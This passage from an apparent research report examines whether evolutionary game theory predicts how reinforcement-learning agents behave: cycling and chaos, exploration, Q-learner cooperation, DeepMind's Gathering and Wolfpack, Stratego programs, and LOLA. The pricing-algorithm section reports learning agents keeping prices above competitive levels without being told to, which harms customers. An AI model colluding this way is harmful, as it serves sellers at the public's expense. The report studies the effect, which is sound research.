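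Real training runs may not follow any of these equations closely. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared measured changes in the variety of a model's choices with two formulas, one for ordinary policy gradient and one for natural gradient, and found weak correlations for both. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that the formulas assume plain gradient steps, while developers use more elaborate optimisers. Many of these scale each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a small gradient need not produce a small step. Many also carry momentum from earlier steps. Ghosh and Nimmaturi (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, model GRPO as a damped oscillator in which momentum acts as inertia. Such a system can overshoot, whereas change under the replicator equation stops as soon as the payoffs are equal.

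Shared weights cause problems here too. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes how lowering the probability of wrong answers in GRPO can also hold back good ones, and traces the effect to particular tokens in the wrong answers.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the effect can reach. The researchers first trained a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, with about equal probability. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the opposite. The questions under the two labels were identical. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, and accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. The model now answered as Alice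 almost every time, although the reward never depended on the name.

A learner with separate numbers for each situation would have kept its behaviour on B, because it never trained on B. The researchers built their model to fail this way, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary models do, but they saw the same pattern in several other models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The result looks very much like selection in that the character that earned more took over, but the competitors were the characters Alice and Bob. A modeller who had listed the strategies as "answer" and "refuse" would have expected a reward for correct answers to produce more answering, but the model stopped answering half the questions altogether.

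## Do learning agents settle down, cycle or behave chaotically?

Even when the replicator equation describes a group of learning agents exactly, the agents may never reach an equilibrium. In some games their strategies circle it forever, and in others they move so irregularly that nobody can predict them for long. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) cites a general result that no learning rule that ignores the other players' payoffs leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game from every starting point. Evolutionary models can often predict whether strategies will settle, cycle or behave chaotically, even when they can't predict the exact path.

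### Why strategies circle in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors earns 1, a loss earns −1 and a tie earns 0. In a large population, let r, p and s be the shares that play rock, paper and scissors. Rock earns s − p on average, because it beats scissors and loses to paper. Paper earns r − s and scissors earns p − r. These three payoffs add up to zero, and the population's average payoff is also zero, because every win is another player's loss. If half the population plays rock and a quarter plays each of the others, paper earns 0.25 and spreads. Once paper is common enough, scissors becomes the best choice, and later rock does.

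Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of each share grows at a rate equal to that strategy's payoff minus the average payoff. Here the three rates add up to zero, so the product of the shares, r × p × s, never changes. In the example it starts at 1/32. It would be 1/27 at equal shares and zero if any share fell to zero, so the population can never reach either state. Each share swings between about 19% and 50% forever.

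Each strategy's average share over time still approaches one third. The logarithm of rock's share changes at the rate s − p, the share of scissors minus the share of paper, so its total change over a period is the average of s − p times the period's length. Rock's share stays between 19% and 50%, which limits that total, so the average of s − p must shrink towards zero as the period grows. The same argument applies to the other two strategies, so the three average shares become equal.

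This average can be a poor guide to what agents do. After training, an agent plays its latest policy, not the average. The average also responds slowly when the game changes. Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025), in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, changed the payoffs of a rock-paper-scissors game every 3,000 steps and found that the averages of replicator-based learners lagged badly. The bias from the old game falls to a tenth only after such a learner has played the new game for nine times as long as it played the old one.

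The circling also depends on the update rule. Zhang and colleagues point out that the Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule, under which players also consider strategies that nobody is using, converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games. Under the replicator equation, the population circles only if time runs continuously. If time moves in steps of ordinary size, the population spirals outwards, towards states in which one strategy has almost vanished.

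### The recurrence theorem

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proved that many other learners cycle too. Like Hedge, which belongs to the same family, these learners keep a running total of each action's payoffs. They play the mixture with the highest total after subtracting a penalty for concentrating on a few actions. A penalty based on entropy gives the replicator equation, and other penalties give other rules, but average regret shrinks to zero under all of them.

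The theorem covers two such agents in a zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which both use every action some of the time. From almost every starting point, their strategies return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often, a property called Poincaré recurrence. This holds even if the agents use different penalties.

To see why, imagine a small cloud of possible starting points, described by the differences between each agent's running totals. An agent's totals grow at rates that depend on its opponent's strategy, not its own, so learning can stretch and bend the cloud but can't change its volume. A conserved quantity, which plays the same role as r × p × s, keeps the cloud within a bounded region. Because its volume stays constant and it can't leave this region, the cloud must eventually pass back over its starting position.

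If no equilibrium uses certain actions, the agents gradually abandon them and, in general, cycle among the rest. They settle on a single point only if the game has just one equilibrium and nobody randomises in it. An engineer therefore can't conclude from low regret that the agents have stopped changing.

The theorem assumes continuous time and exact payoffs. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) extends it to games with several moves and hidden information, provided the payoffs meet an additional condition. These results do not cover neural networks whose weights affect many decisions at once.

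### How common is chaos?

Strategies can return near their starting point in a regular or irregular pattern. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) simulated two rock-paper-scissors players, each learning a separate strategy by the replicator equation. They varied how much the first player won from the second in a tie. When that amount was zero, the paths were regular. When it was a quarter of the reward for winning, three of the five starting points they analysed numerically gave chaos, and when it was half, four did.

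In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. In the fastest case with the smaller tie payment, the gap between paths from two nearly identical starting points doubled about every 14 units of time. Regular and chaotic paths also lay so close together that knowing the approximate starting point was not enough to predict which kind would follow. On average the players still earned their equilibrium payoffs, although these payoffs fluctuated more. Sato and colleagues argue that intelligent players might remain in chaos because an opponent can learn to exploit a regular cycle, while a chaotic path is hard to anticipate.

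Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, studied how often learning becomes chaotic. They generated two-player games with random payoffs, in which each player had 50 possible moves, then simulated players who favoured moves that had done well. A memory setting controlled how quickly old payoffs lost their influence. With perfect memory, the model reduces to the replicator equation.

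Learning usually settled when the players' payoffs were almost exactly opposed and their memories were short. With long memories and unrelated payoffs, it usually did not settle, and it was chaotic over a large range of settings. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) calculated that in complicated random games the range of settings with stable learning shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. In *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks*, Griffin, Semonsen and Belmonte (2020) showed that even ordinary rock-paper-scissors, which is regular for two players, becomes chaotic when three play it in a ring.

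Two assumptions limit what these results imply for AI. First, chaos is common among games with random payoffs, but many games of practical interest, such as the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, have a simpler structure that lets learners settle. Second, Galla and Farmer's players know what every move would have earned. In one simulation, the probability of a move fell as low as 10⁻⁷², and such moves could later become common again. A policy gradient agent learns only from the moves it plays, so it would never rediscover a move that rare.

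### How exploration stabilises learning

Forgetting makes learning more stable because it weakens old preferences, and exploration has the same effect. In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked out this effect for stochastic games, in which the agents' actions also change the situation, or state, they face next.

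Each agent uses an actor-critic method. The critic estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, and the actor shifts the policy towards actions with higher values. The actor also receives an entropy bonus of strength η. In the simulations of the first game below, the critic's learning rate was 100,000 times the actor's, so the value estimates could adjust to the current policies before those policies changed much. Because the critic learns so much faster, the researchers could replace its noisy estimates with exact long-run values, which gives a replicator equation with an added exploration term for each agent in each state.

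The equation is simplest in terms of z, the logarithm of an action's probability divided by the probability of some reference action:

dz/dt = D − ηz

D is the action's long-run value minus that of the reference action. Without exploration (η = 0), z adds up all past advantages at full weight. With exploration, old advantages fade over a time of about 1/η, so an agent keeps a strong preference only while the preferred action continues to earn more.

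Geng and colleagues proved that learning without exploration conserves a weighted version of the volume in the recurrence theorem. An equilibrium in which agents mix all their actions therefore cannot attract nearby strategies, but outcomes in which agents stop randomising still can. With exploration, a mixed equilibrium is stable exactly when η exceeds the fastest rate at which small deviations would otherwise grow.

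They tested this on a version of matching pennies with two states. In state A the first player wins if the coins match, and in state B the second player does. The state switches whenever the first player chooses heads. When agents cared only about immediate rewards, their policies followed closed loops. When they gave each future round 95% of the weight of the one before, learning became chaotic, and changing the initial probabilities by 0.001 eventually led to very different paths. With η = 0.1 the chaos disappeared, and agents from all ten randomly chosen starting points ended up playing heads half the time.

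Random choices don't always make learning settle down. *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty, 2023) studied several patterns of mistakes and found that they can control chaos, but that learning with mistakes can itself cycle or behave chaotically.

### When exploration also raises cooperation

The second game in the study by Geng and colleagues is a prisoner's dilemma in which defection damages the environment. In the prosperous state, an agent that cooperates loses 1 and its partner gains 5. If both cooperate, each earns 4 and the state stays prosperous. Any defection moves them to a degraded state, where both earn nothing and there is a 5% chance of recovery each round.

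Suppose each future round has 90% of the weight of the one before. If both agents always cooperate, the long-run value to each is 40. An agent that defects once and then returns to cooperation gets only about 16. But if the partner always defects, the environment will degrade anyway, and cooperating only lowers the agent's own payoff by 1. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection can therefore both sustain themselves, and without exploration the outcome depends on how the agents start.

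Exploration weakens both habits, but defection has much less to sustain it. Its advantage against a defector is 1, while the advantage of cooperation against a cooperator is about 24. A moderate η therefore eliminates the defecting equilibrium and leaves the cooperative one almost intact. Solving the study's equilibrium condition for the four exploration levels it illustrates gives:

| Exploration (η) | Probability of cooperating at each stable equilibrium |
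|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 13%, or nearly 100% |
| 1.5 | nearly 100% |
| 3 | about 52%, or nearly 100% |
| 5.5 | about 51% |

A moderate amount of exploration (η = 1.5) makes cooperation possible, and agents reach it from every starting point at which they sometimes choose each action. Too much exploration (η = 5.5) destroys that cooperation, because agents then choose the two actions with almost equal probability.

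Exploration helps only because cooperation already gives agents more reward in the long run, unlike in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The result also depends on the learning method. The agents store a separate probability for each action in each state, and their update has the replicator form, which lacks the extra factor that slows ordinary policy gradient. It is not known whether large neural networks would show the same transition at similar values of η.

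### Stratego and the evidence from deep networks

The best-known engineering use of these ideas is DeepNash, a program that the AI company DeepMind built to play Stratego, a board game in which each player commands 40 pieces whose identities the opponent can't see. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes its learning method, R-NaD, which is designed to make self-play converge instead of cycling. R-NaD penalises each player for moving away from a reference policy, so that solutions of the replicator equation converge to a single point in the modified game. That point becomes the new reference policy, and the process repeats.

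In their matching pennies example, the reference policy starts at 99.9% heads. The first round of learning settles at about 90% heads for one player and 26% for the other. Repeating the process brings both players to the true equilibrium of 50%. A fixed penalty would have stopped them short of it, so the reference has to move. For Stratego, DeepNash approximated this process with a neural network and the NeuRD update from the previous section. It won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website in April 2022 and reached third place.

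Later work showed that DeepNash was weaker than this ranking suggested. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that most strong players had already left Gravon, and that DeepNash lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced at a 2023 demonstration. The paper's program, Ataraxos, beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. The paper estimates that training DeepNash would have cost at least $3 million at 2025 prices, compared with less than $8,000 for Ataraxos.

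Ataraxos kept damping but replaced the replicator-based update with a regularised form of policy gradient. Both the regularisation and the updates are large early in training and smaller later. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an even simpler method for a fast strategy game with hidden information. The agent learned by policy gradient with an entropy bonus, playing only against the current version of itself, and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

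These projects offer indirect evidence that deep networks can cycle. Perolat and colleagues describe how earlier teams struggled to stabilise self-play in complex video games, and how some succeeded by training agents against their own past versions. Sokota and colleagues write that hidden information makes undamped learning "cyclical, divergent, or chaotic". Straka and colleagues averaged a network's weights over roughly the last thousand training iterations. After the early part of training, the averaged network was stronger than the latest one by 65 Elo points on average, which corresponds to winning about 59% of games. Averaging should help if the latest policy circles a good strategy, but it would also help if each update added noise, and Straka and colleagues leave the cause open. A direct test for chaos would be to start two training runs almost identically and measure how quickly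 they separate.

### What a forecast can specify

A modeller can often predict from the payoffs and the update rule whether agents will settle down, cycle or behave chaotically. Opposed payoffs with little exploration suggest cycles, more players make irregular motion more likely, and enough exploration usually makes agents settle down. Because a population may never reach an equilibrium, *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) proposes ranking agents by the sets of strategies among which the population keeps moving.

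Timing is much harder to predict. In two-state matching pennies without exploration, Geng and colleagues' equations closely matched the simulated agents' behavior when the agents gave little weight to future rewards. When learning was chaotic, theory and simulation agreed at first and then diverged. Learning rates can also affect whether a population settles down or becomes chaotic. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes a population of two equal-sized groups, one of which learns three times as fast as the other. The population converges at low learning rates, but raising both rates in proportion makes it unstable or chaotic.

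Agents that do settle may reach any of several equilibria. This is common when their interests are aligned. In the 2016 preprint of the paper by Sanders and colleagues, random games with positively correlated payoffs often had many stable outcomes. To predict which one the agents will reach, a forecaster needs to know their initial policies as well as the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma with η = 0.5, agents with the same algorithm and payoffs end up cooperating either almost always or only about 13% of the time, depending on their initial policies.

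## Do reinforcement learners cooperate or fight as the models predict?

The replicator equation predicts that everyone will end up defecting in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Reinforcement learners usually do, if they explore enough to learn what reward each action brings. The prediction is less reliable when agents remember earlier rounds and value rewards from later ones, because several outcomes can then be stable. It is also less reliable when cooperating or fighting is a skill that agents have to learn.

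### Defection in the one-shot game

Agents learn over many rounds, so "one-shot" here means that they ignore earlier rounds when they choose. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case using the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a larger benefit b. The agents use Q-learning and pick the action with the higher estimated value, except in a fraction ε of rounds, when they choose at random. For every value of ε, mutual defection is the only outcome in which each agent's preferred action is also its best reply.

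Q-learners can nevertheless cooperate for long periods in this game, because they update only the estimate for the action they take. Suppose two agents start with high estimates for both actions and then defect. Their estimate for defection soon falls towards the poor payoff from mutual defection, while their estimate for cooperation stays high. Once defection has the lower estimate, both agents switch to cooperation and earn more. In simulations, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, observed a repeating cycle. Agents defected when their estimate for cooperation occasionally slipped below the one for defection, but their estimate for defection fell almost at once and they went back to cooperating. The cycle appeared only when cooperation was highly productive.

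Geng and colleagues show that such cooperation can persist if the exploration rate ε is below 1 − √(c/b) and the agents start with high enough estimates. This threshold is 50% when the benefit b is four times the cost c, and about 29% when it is twice the cost. They call this a pseudo-equilibrium because each agent would still earn more by defecting but explores too little to find this out.

Cooperation of this kind can also be short-lived. In the simulations in *Learned Collusion* (2023), pairs of simple Q-learners often escaped from defection within 10,000 rounds, but their cooperation soon became disorganised, with at least one of them usually defecting. Their estimates of both actions' values then fell, and they became stuck in defection for a long time. The evolutionary forecast is therefore a better guide to the eventual behaviour of accurate learners than to what an observer might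 see during a particular run.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

An agent that remembers the previous round can respond differently to each of the four combinations of the two players' moves. The cooperative strategy that Q-learners most often find is win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov. It cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. A player using it therefore repeats its move after earning one of the two higher payoffs and changes it after earning one of the two lower ones.

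Whether win-stay, lose-shift is stable depends on the discount factor, the weight an agent gives to a reward one round later compared with the same reward now. Call the payoffs T for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector. If both players use win-stay, lose-shift and one of them defects once, the defector earns T instead of R. In the next round both defect, because their moves differed, so the defector earns P instead of R. After that both cooperate again. Defecting gains T − R immediately and loses R − P one round later, which is a net loss if the discount factor is greater than (T − R)/(R − P). *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) gives the same condition and adds that exploration must be low.

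With the common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier in this report, the ratio is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1. A discount factor is always below 1, so win-stay, lose-shift is not stable in that game, however patient the agents are. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, used payoffs of 6, 4, 1 and 0, which give a ratio of two thirds. They simulated discount factors of 0.9 and 0.2 and concluded that the strategy is an equilibrium of learning when the discount factor is high enough. The one-shot forecast is defection in both prisoner's dilemmas, but patient learners can sustain cooperation through win-stay, lose-shift only in the second.

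Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, is not an equilibrium for these learners. According to Geng and colleagues, the best reply to it is to always cooperate if the agent is patient and always defect if it isn't, so neither kind learns tit-for-tat in return. Grim trigger, which cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever, can be an equilibrium, but a single defection made while exploring can end cooperation permanently.

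Tit-for-tat reappears when agents learn which strategy to use instead of which move to make. Geng and colleagues gave agents a menu of strategies that respond to the partner's last move and rewarded each strategy by its long-run payoff against the current population. The agents moved from always defecting to tit-for-tat, and then to a generous version that sometimes forgives a defection. They ended up cycling among generous tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and a strategy that does the opposite of tit-for-tat, with cooperation close to 100% throughout. This kind of learning closely resembles selection among strategies in an evolving population, so evolutionary predictions about strategies are more likely to hold for agents that choose between whole strategies than for agents that learn a separate move for each situation.

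### How defectors learn to cooperate

A stable cooperative strategy is of little use if agents that start by defecting never reach it. Bertrand and colleagues proved that a Q-learner playing against a copy of itself can move from defection to such a strategy if its initial estimates of the value of cooperating are suitably high. The switch depends on the same lag between estimates as in the one-shot game.

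At first both copies defect every time, so the agent updates only its estimate for defecting after mutual defection. Once that estimate falls below the one for cooperating, the agent begins to cooperate after mutual defection. It still defects after mutual cooperation, so the copies alternate between cooperating together and defecting together. During this phase the agent learns that defecting after mutual cooperation leads to a poor round. Once the estimate for doing so falls below the estimate for continuing to cooperate, the agent has reached win-stay, lose-shift, and it stays there. The length of each phase is inversely proportional to the learning rate, which sets how far each new result moves an estimate.

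With a small amount of exploration, the result still holds with high probability, but in the researchers' simulations with 20% exploration, the agents did not learn to cooperate. The proof also relies on self-play, in which the two copies share one table of estimates. Without exploration, they therefore always switch to cooperation in the same round, and neither is exploited for trying it first. Separate learners don't have this protection. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023), cited by Bertrand and colleagues, reports simulations in which separate learners switched between strategies but still played win-stay, lose-shift most of the time.

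Chance can also lead agents from defection to cooperation. Geng and colleagues varied how many interactions agents had before each learning update. Smaller samples give noisier estimates, so cooperation is more likely to look better than defection by chance. In a stag hunt, a game where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, agents that began by defecting switched to cooperation sooner when the samples were small. The rate of switching fell exponentially as the samples grew. Chance plays a similar role in small evolving populations.

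### Which learning settings favour cooperation

Zheng and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Ding and colleagues mapped how cooperation between two Q-learners varied with learning rate and discount factor, at an exploration rate of 1%. Cooperation was high when the learning rate was low and the discount factor was high, so that agents retained past experience and gave weight to future rewards. When the learning rate and discount factor were both low, the agents still cooperated, but less. Elsewhere they defected. Near some of the borders between these regions, one player earned noticeably more than the other, although both used the same algorithm.

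Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, calculated the discount factor above which cooperation should become more common than defection if agents never stop exploring. Such agents don't settle on one strategy permanently, so the researchers measured how much time they spend on each. An agent leaves an equilibrium when random experience reverses the order of its estimated values for cooperating and defecting in some situation, which is most likely where those values are closest. The researchers therefore compared the smallest gap between the values under win-stay, lose-shift with the smallest under constant defection. They predicted that cooperation overtakes defection at the discount factor where these two gaps are equal.

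For the donation game with very little exploration, their formula simplifies to 2c/(b − c). That is twice the discount factor needed for win-stay, lose-shift to be stable at all:

| Benefit of cooperation | Discount factor at which win-stay, lose-shift is stable | Discount factor at which it is more robust than defection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the cost | never | never |
| 3 times the cost | above 0.5 | never |
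| 5 times the cost | above 0.25 | above 0.5 |
| 9 times the cost | above 0.125 | above 0.25 |

In the second row, patient agents could sustain cooperation for a while, but in the long run they would probably defect more than they cooperate. More exploration raises the boundary. With T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.1 and S = 0, it is 0.43 when exploration is close to zero, 0.54 when agents choose at random 10% of the time and 0.71 at 20%. By contrast, moderate exploration helped cooperation in the previous section's game with a degradable environment because it removed the defecting equilibrium.

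Meylahn and Schäfer tested the boundary on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with ten runs of 200 million rounds each. On their scale, perfect prediction scores 1 and giving the same answer every time scores at most 0.5. The boundary scored about 0.95 for predicting whether mutual defection would take up most of the rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for mutual cooperation. Many agents that stopped defecting together didn't cooperate but exploited each other about equally often, which still gave them higher payoffs than constant mutual defection. The boundary is better at predicting when agents will stop defecting together than what they will do instead.

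Other studies of Q-learners also found that a high discount factor helps cooperation. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026), which placed agents on a grid, cooperation was negligible at discount factors of 0.7 or below. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) added reputations and found that cooperation rose markedly with the discount factor.

The effect of the learning rate is less consistent. Barfuss and Meylahn found that a low rate favours cooperation, as did the study with reputations. A slow learner averages over many rounds, so one bad experience changes its behaviour less. But on the grid, a higher rate reduced cooperation when agents had few neighbours and increased it when they had many. Agents with many neighbours face more distinct situations and meet each one less often, so slow learners don't get enough practice. Whether a given learning rate is low enough for cooperation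 therefore depends on how much experience the agents will have.

### Public goods under imitation and Q-learning

*Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) directly compares learning with imitation. It places 10,000 agents on a square grid, and each agent plays in a group with its four neighbours. When the growth factor r is below 5, contributing to a group of five lowers an agent's own payoff, and the replicator equation predicts that contributions disappear in a well-mixed population.

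When agents copied their neighbours by the Fermi rule, cooperation survived once the growth factor r exceeded about 4.59, or 4.80 if all agents updated at the same time. With Q-learning, where all agents also updated at the same time, the threshold was 3.29. It fell to 2.02 when agents could stay out of the game and take a small fixed income instead. An evolutionary model based on imitation would therefore have predicted no cooperation over a wide range of growth factors where the Q-learners did cooperate.

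Cooperation also survived in different ways. Imitators formed clusters of cooperators who mostly met each other, while cooperating Q-learners were scattered across the grid. Each agent could see whether cooperators or defectors were more common among its neighbours, and cooperation arose mainly where defectors were more common. The researchers explain that agents learned to avoid universal defection, where nobody earns anything, because one cooperator can lead to better rounds later.

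The Q-learners differed in more than their update rule, because they also valued future rewards, saw information about their neighbours and learned only from the group game they started themselves. Just above the threshold, a typical agent's estimates for the two actions stayed close, and the estimate for defection was higher most of the time. This looks similar to the pseudo-equilibrium in the one-shot game, so some of the cooperation may come from unsettled estimates rather than a lasting reason to contribute.

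Geng and colleagues give a condition under which contributing is a best reply. In their model, the growth factor is r₁ in a prosperous state and r₂ in a degraded one. Each defector makes degradation more likely, and recovery requires everyone to cooperate. If γ(r₁ − r₂) is at least 1, where γ is the discount factor, unconditional cooperation is stable in groups smaller than r₁ + γ(r₁ − r₂). With r₁ = 3, r₂ = 1.5 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 4.35, so groups of four can sustain cooperation but groups of five cannot. Without the change of state, defection is again the only equilibrium.

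### Gathering and Wolfpack

In all these games, an agent cooperates or defects by choosing one of two moves. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) reports the classic experiment on agents that have to learn how to do either. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind trained pairs of agents with deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the value of each action from an image of the surroundings. Each agent treated the other as part of its environment.

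In the first game, Gathering, two agents collect apples that grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam at its rival, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a set time. Hitting the rival earns no reward directly, but removing it leaves the attacker alone with the apples. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly and when rivals were removed for longer. Agents were less aggressive when apples were plentiful, since one agent couldn't have collected them all.

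The hawk-dove game predicts only part of how agents behaved in Gathering. It correctly predicts more fighting when apples are scarce, because there is then more to gain by driving off a rival. But it also predicts less fighting when injuries are more serious, and a modeller might treat a longer removal from the game as a more serious injury. Longer removals in fact made agents more aggressive, because they gave the attacker more time alone with the apples. Firing is also an imperfect measure of aggression, since an agent with no apples to collect gives up little by firing. Some of the extra firing under scarcity could therefore reflect idle time rather than effective attacks.

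In the second game, Wolfpack, two agents play wolves hunting a single prey. When one touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. As the researchers increased this extra reward or the distance, the wolves made more captures together. Some learned to meet first and then hunt as a pair, while others learned to find the prey and wait for their partner.

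Leibo and colleagues then built an empirical game, a payoff table measured by letting trained agents play one another. For Gathering, agents trained where apples were plentiful served as cooperators and agents trained under scarcity as defectors. For Wolfpack, they used agents trained with high and low rewards for hunting together. Both games could produce the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so a two-strategy evolutionary model would lead to the same kind of forecast for each.

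Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. The researchers' explanation is that larger networks were better able to learn the harder behaviour in each game. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring its rival, but attacking requires the skill to aim at a moving target. In Wolfpack, coordinating with a partner is harder than hunting alone.

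Payoff tables and the replicator equation can't predict this because they account for what strategies earn once agents have mastered them, but not for how hard the strategies are to learn. The experiment compared only two network sizes, and the default was tiny, with two layers of 32 units. It shows that greater ability can make agents more cooperative or more aggressive, but it gives no reason to expect either effect in general.

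Agents that gave more weight to future rewards (those with higher discount factors) defected more in both games, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma a high discount factor helps agents cooperate. In Gathering, this is probably because attacking takes time and benefits the attacker only later, when it has the apples to itself. Foresight favours whichever behaviour has delayed rewards, so a forecaster who knows only that agents are far-sighted can't predict whether they will cooperate or fight.

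### Later work with deep networks

Later experiments suggest that neural networks can learn win-stay, lose-shift too, not just agents with small tables of estimates. In the 2025 version of their paper, Bertrand and colleagues trained a small deep Q-network on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It first played 500 iterations against a random opponent, which taught it to defect. It then played against itself while its exploration rate fell from 50% to 1%. After about 6,000 iterations it had learned win-stay, lose-shift, moving from defection to cooperation broadly as the theory predicts. Because this result comes from self-play in a game with two moves, it doesn't show that separately trained networks would do the same in a world like Gathering.

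Reinforcement learning can also find strategies that evolutionary modellers had not included in their models. In their review, Zheng and colleagues describe how Su and colleagues used multi-agent reinforcement learning to discover a strategy called memory-two bilateral reciprocity, which takes the last two rounds into account. It outperformed most known strategies in pairwise play. When the researchers added it to an evolutionary model to test whether it would spread, it became dominant in the population and raised the level of cooperation.

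### Pricing algorithms

Competing sellers face a social dilemma too. Each can gain customers by undercutting the others, but all earn more if prices stay high. Here, cooperation between pricing algorithms harms customers. By 2015, a third of Amazon's largest third-party sellers were using pricing software, according to a study that Bertrand and colleagues cite.

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues reported that Q-learning algorithms could keep simulated prices above the competitive level without being instructed to collude. The algorithms appeared to reward a rival for keeping its price high and punish it for undercutting. As in many such simulations, exploration declined over time, so the algorithms eventually stopped learning and settled on a stable policy.

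Economists disagree about what causes those high prices. If the algorithms have learned to retaliate, a seller that cuts its price will lose more in the following rounds than it gains at first, so high prices are an equilibrium. According to Meylahn and Schäfer, Abada and Lambin argued instead that declining exploration is a key cause and that the apparent punishments may be by-products of learning. On this view, the algorithms stop experimenting before they learn that undercutting would be profitable.

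Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations show that incomplete learning can be enough to produce cooperation. Their algorithms cooperated much of the time even though they had no memory of past play and so could not have punished anyone. Bertrand and colleagues show that retaliation can also support cooperation. Win-stay, lose-shift punishes each defection with a round of mutual defection, and neither player can gain by abandoning it alone, whatever has happened in earlier rounds.

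The most recent evidence weakens the claim that agents cooperate only if they eventually stop exploring. Meylahn and Schäfer kept exploration constant, between 10% and 20% in their main simulations, and their agents still spent most of their time on cooperative strategies when the payoffs and the discount factor were favourable. But these agents chose between two moves in a prisoner's dilemma, while real sellers choose among many prices and face changing demand. Meylahn and Schäfer also note that calling this collusion would require showing that firms have an incentive to use such algorithms and are likely to do so.

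The dispute affects what to expect as pricing software improves. If high prices come from incomplete learning, a seller with a better algorithm should discover that undercutting is profitable, and prices should fall. If they come from retaliation, a better algorithm gives a seller no reason to undercut, and prices can stay high.

Evidence from real markets doesn't yet settle the question. Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing tools based on machine learning spread after 2017. Bertrand and colleagues report that adopting the tools raised profit margins only where several competitors used them. This suggests that the interaction between algorithms matters, not just each station's better pricing. But either retaliation or incomplete learning could produce this pattern, because in both cases a station's prices stay high only while its rivals' algorithms keep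 theirs high too.

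## What changes when agents anticipate, read or copy one another?

Besides imitating others and learning from their own rewards, some AI agents can account for how their behaviour will change what another agent learns, read another agent's program, or meet exact copies of themselves. Each of these can replace mutual defection with cooperation, but only under conditions that are easy to overlook.

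### Shaping what another agent learns

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method known as LOLA. An ordinary learner, which they call naive, adjusts its policy to earn more against the other agent's current policy. A LOLA agent adjusts its policy to earn more against the policy the other agent will have after its next learning step. Let V₁ and V₂ be the two agents' expected rewards and θ₁ and θ₂ the parameters of their policies. If each policy has a single parameter, agent 1 changes θ₁ in proportion to:

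naive learner: ∂V₁/∂θ₁

LOLA: ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

Here η is the size of the other agent's learning step. The extra term multiplies how much agent 1 gains from a change in agent 2's policy by how much agent 1 can influence the direction of that change.

For example, suppose that cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, and that the game has many rounds. Agent 1 cooperates with probability x after its partner cooperates and with probability y after its partner defects. Agent 2 cooperates with probability q whatever has happened. Agent 2's average reward is then 3[qx + (1 − q)y] − q, which changes with q at a rate of 3(x − y) − 1. Agent 2 therefore learns to cooperate only if x exceeds y by more than 1/3.

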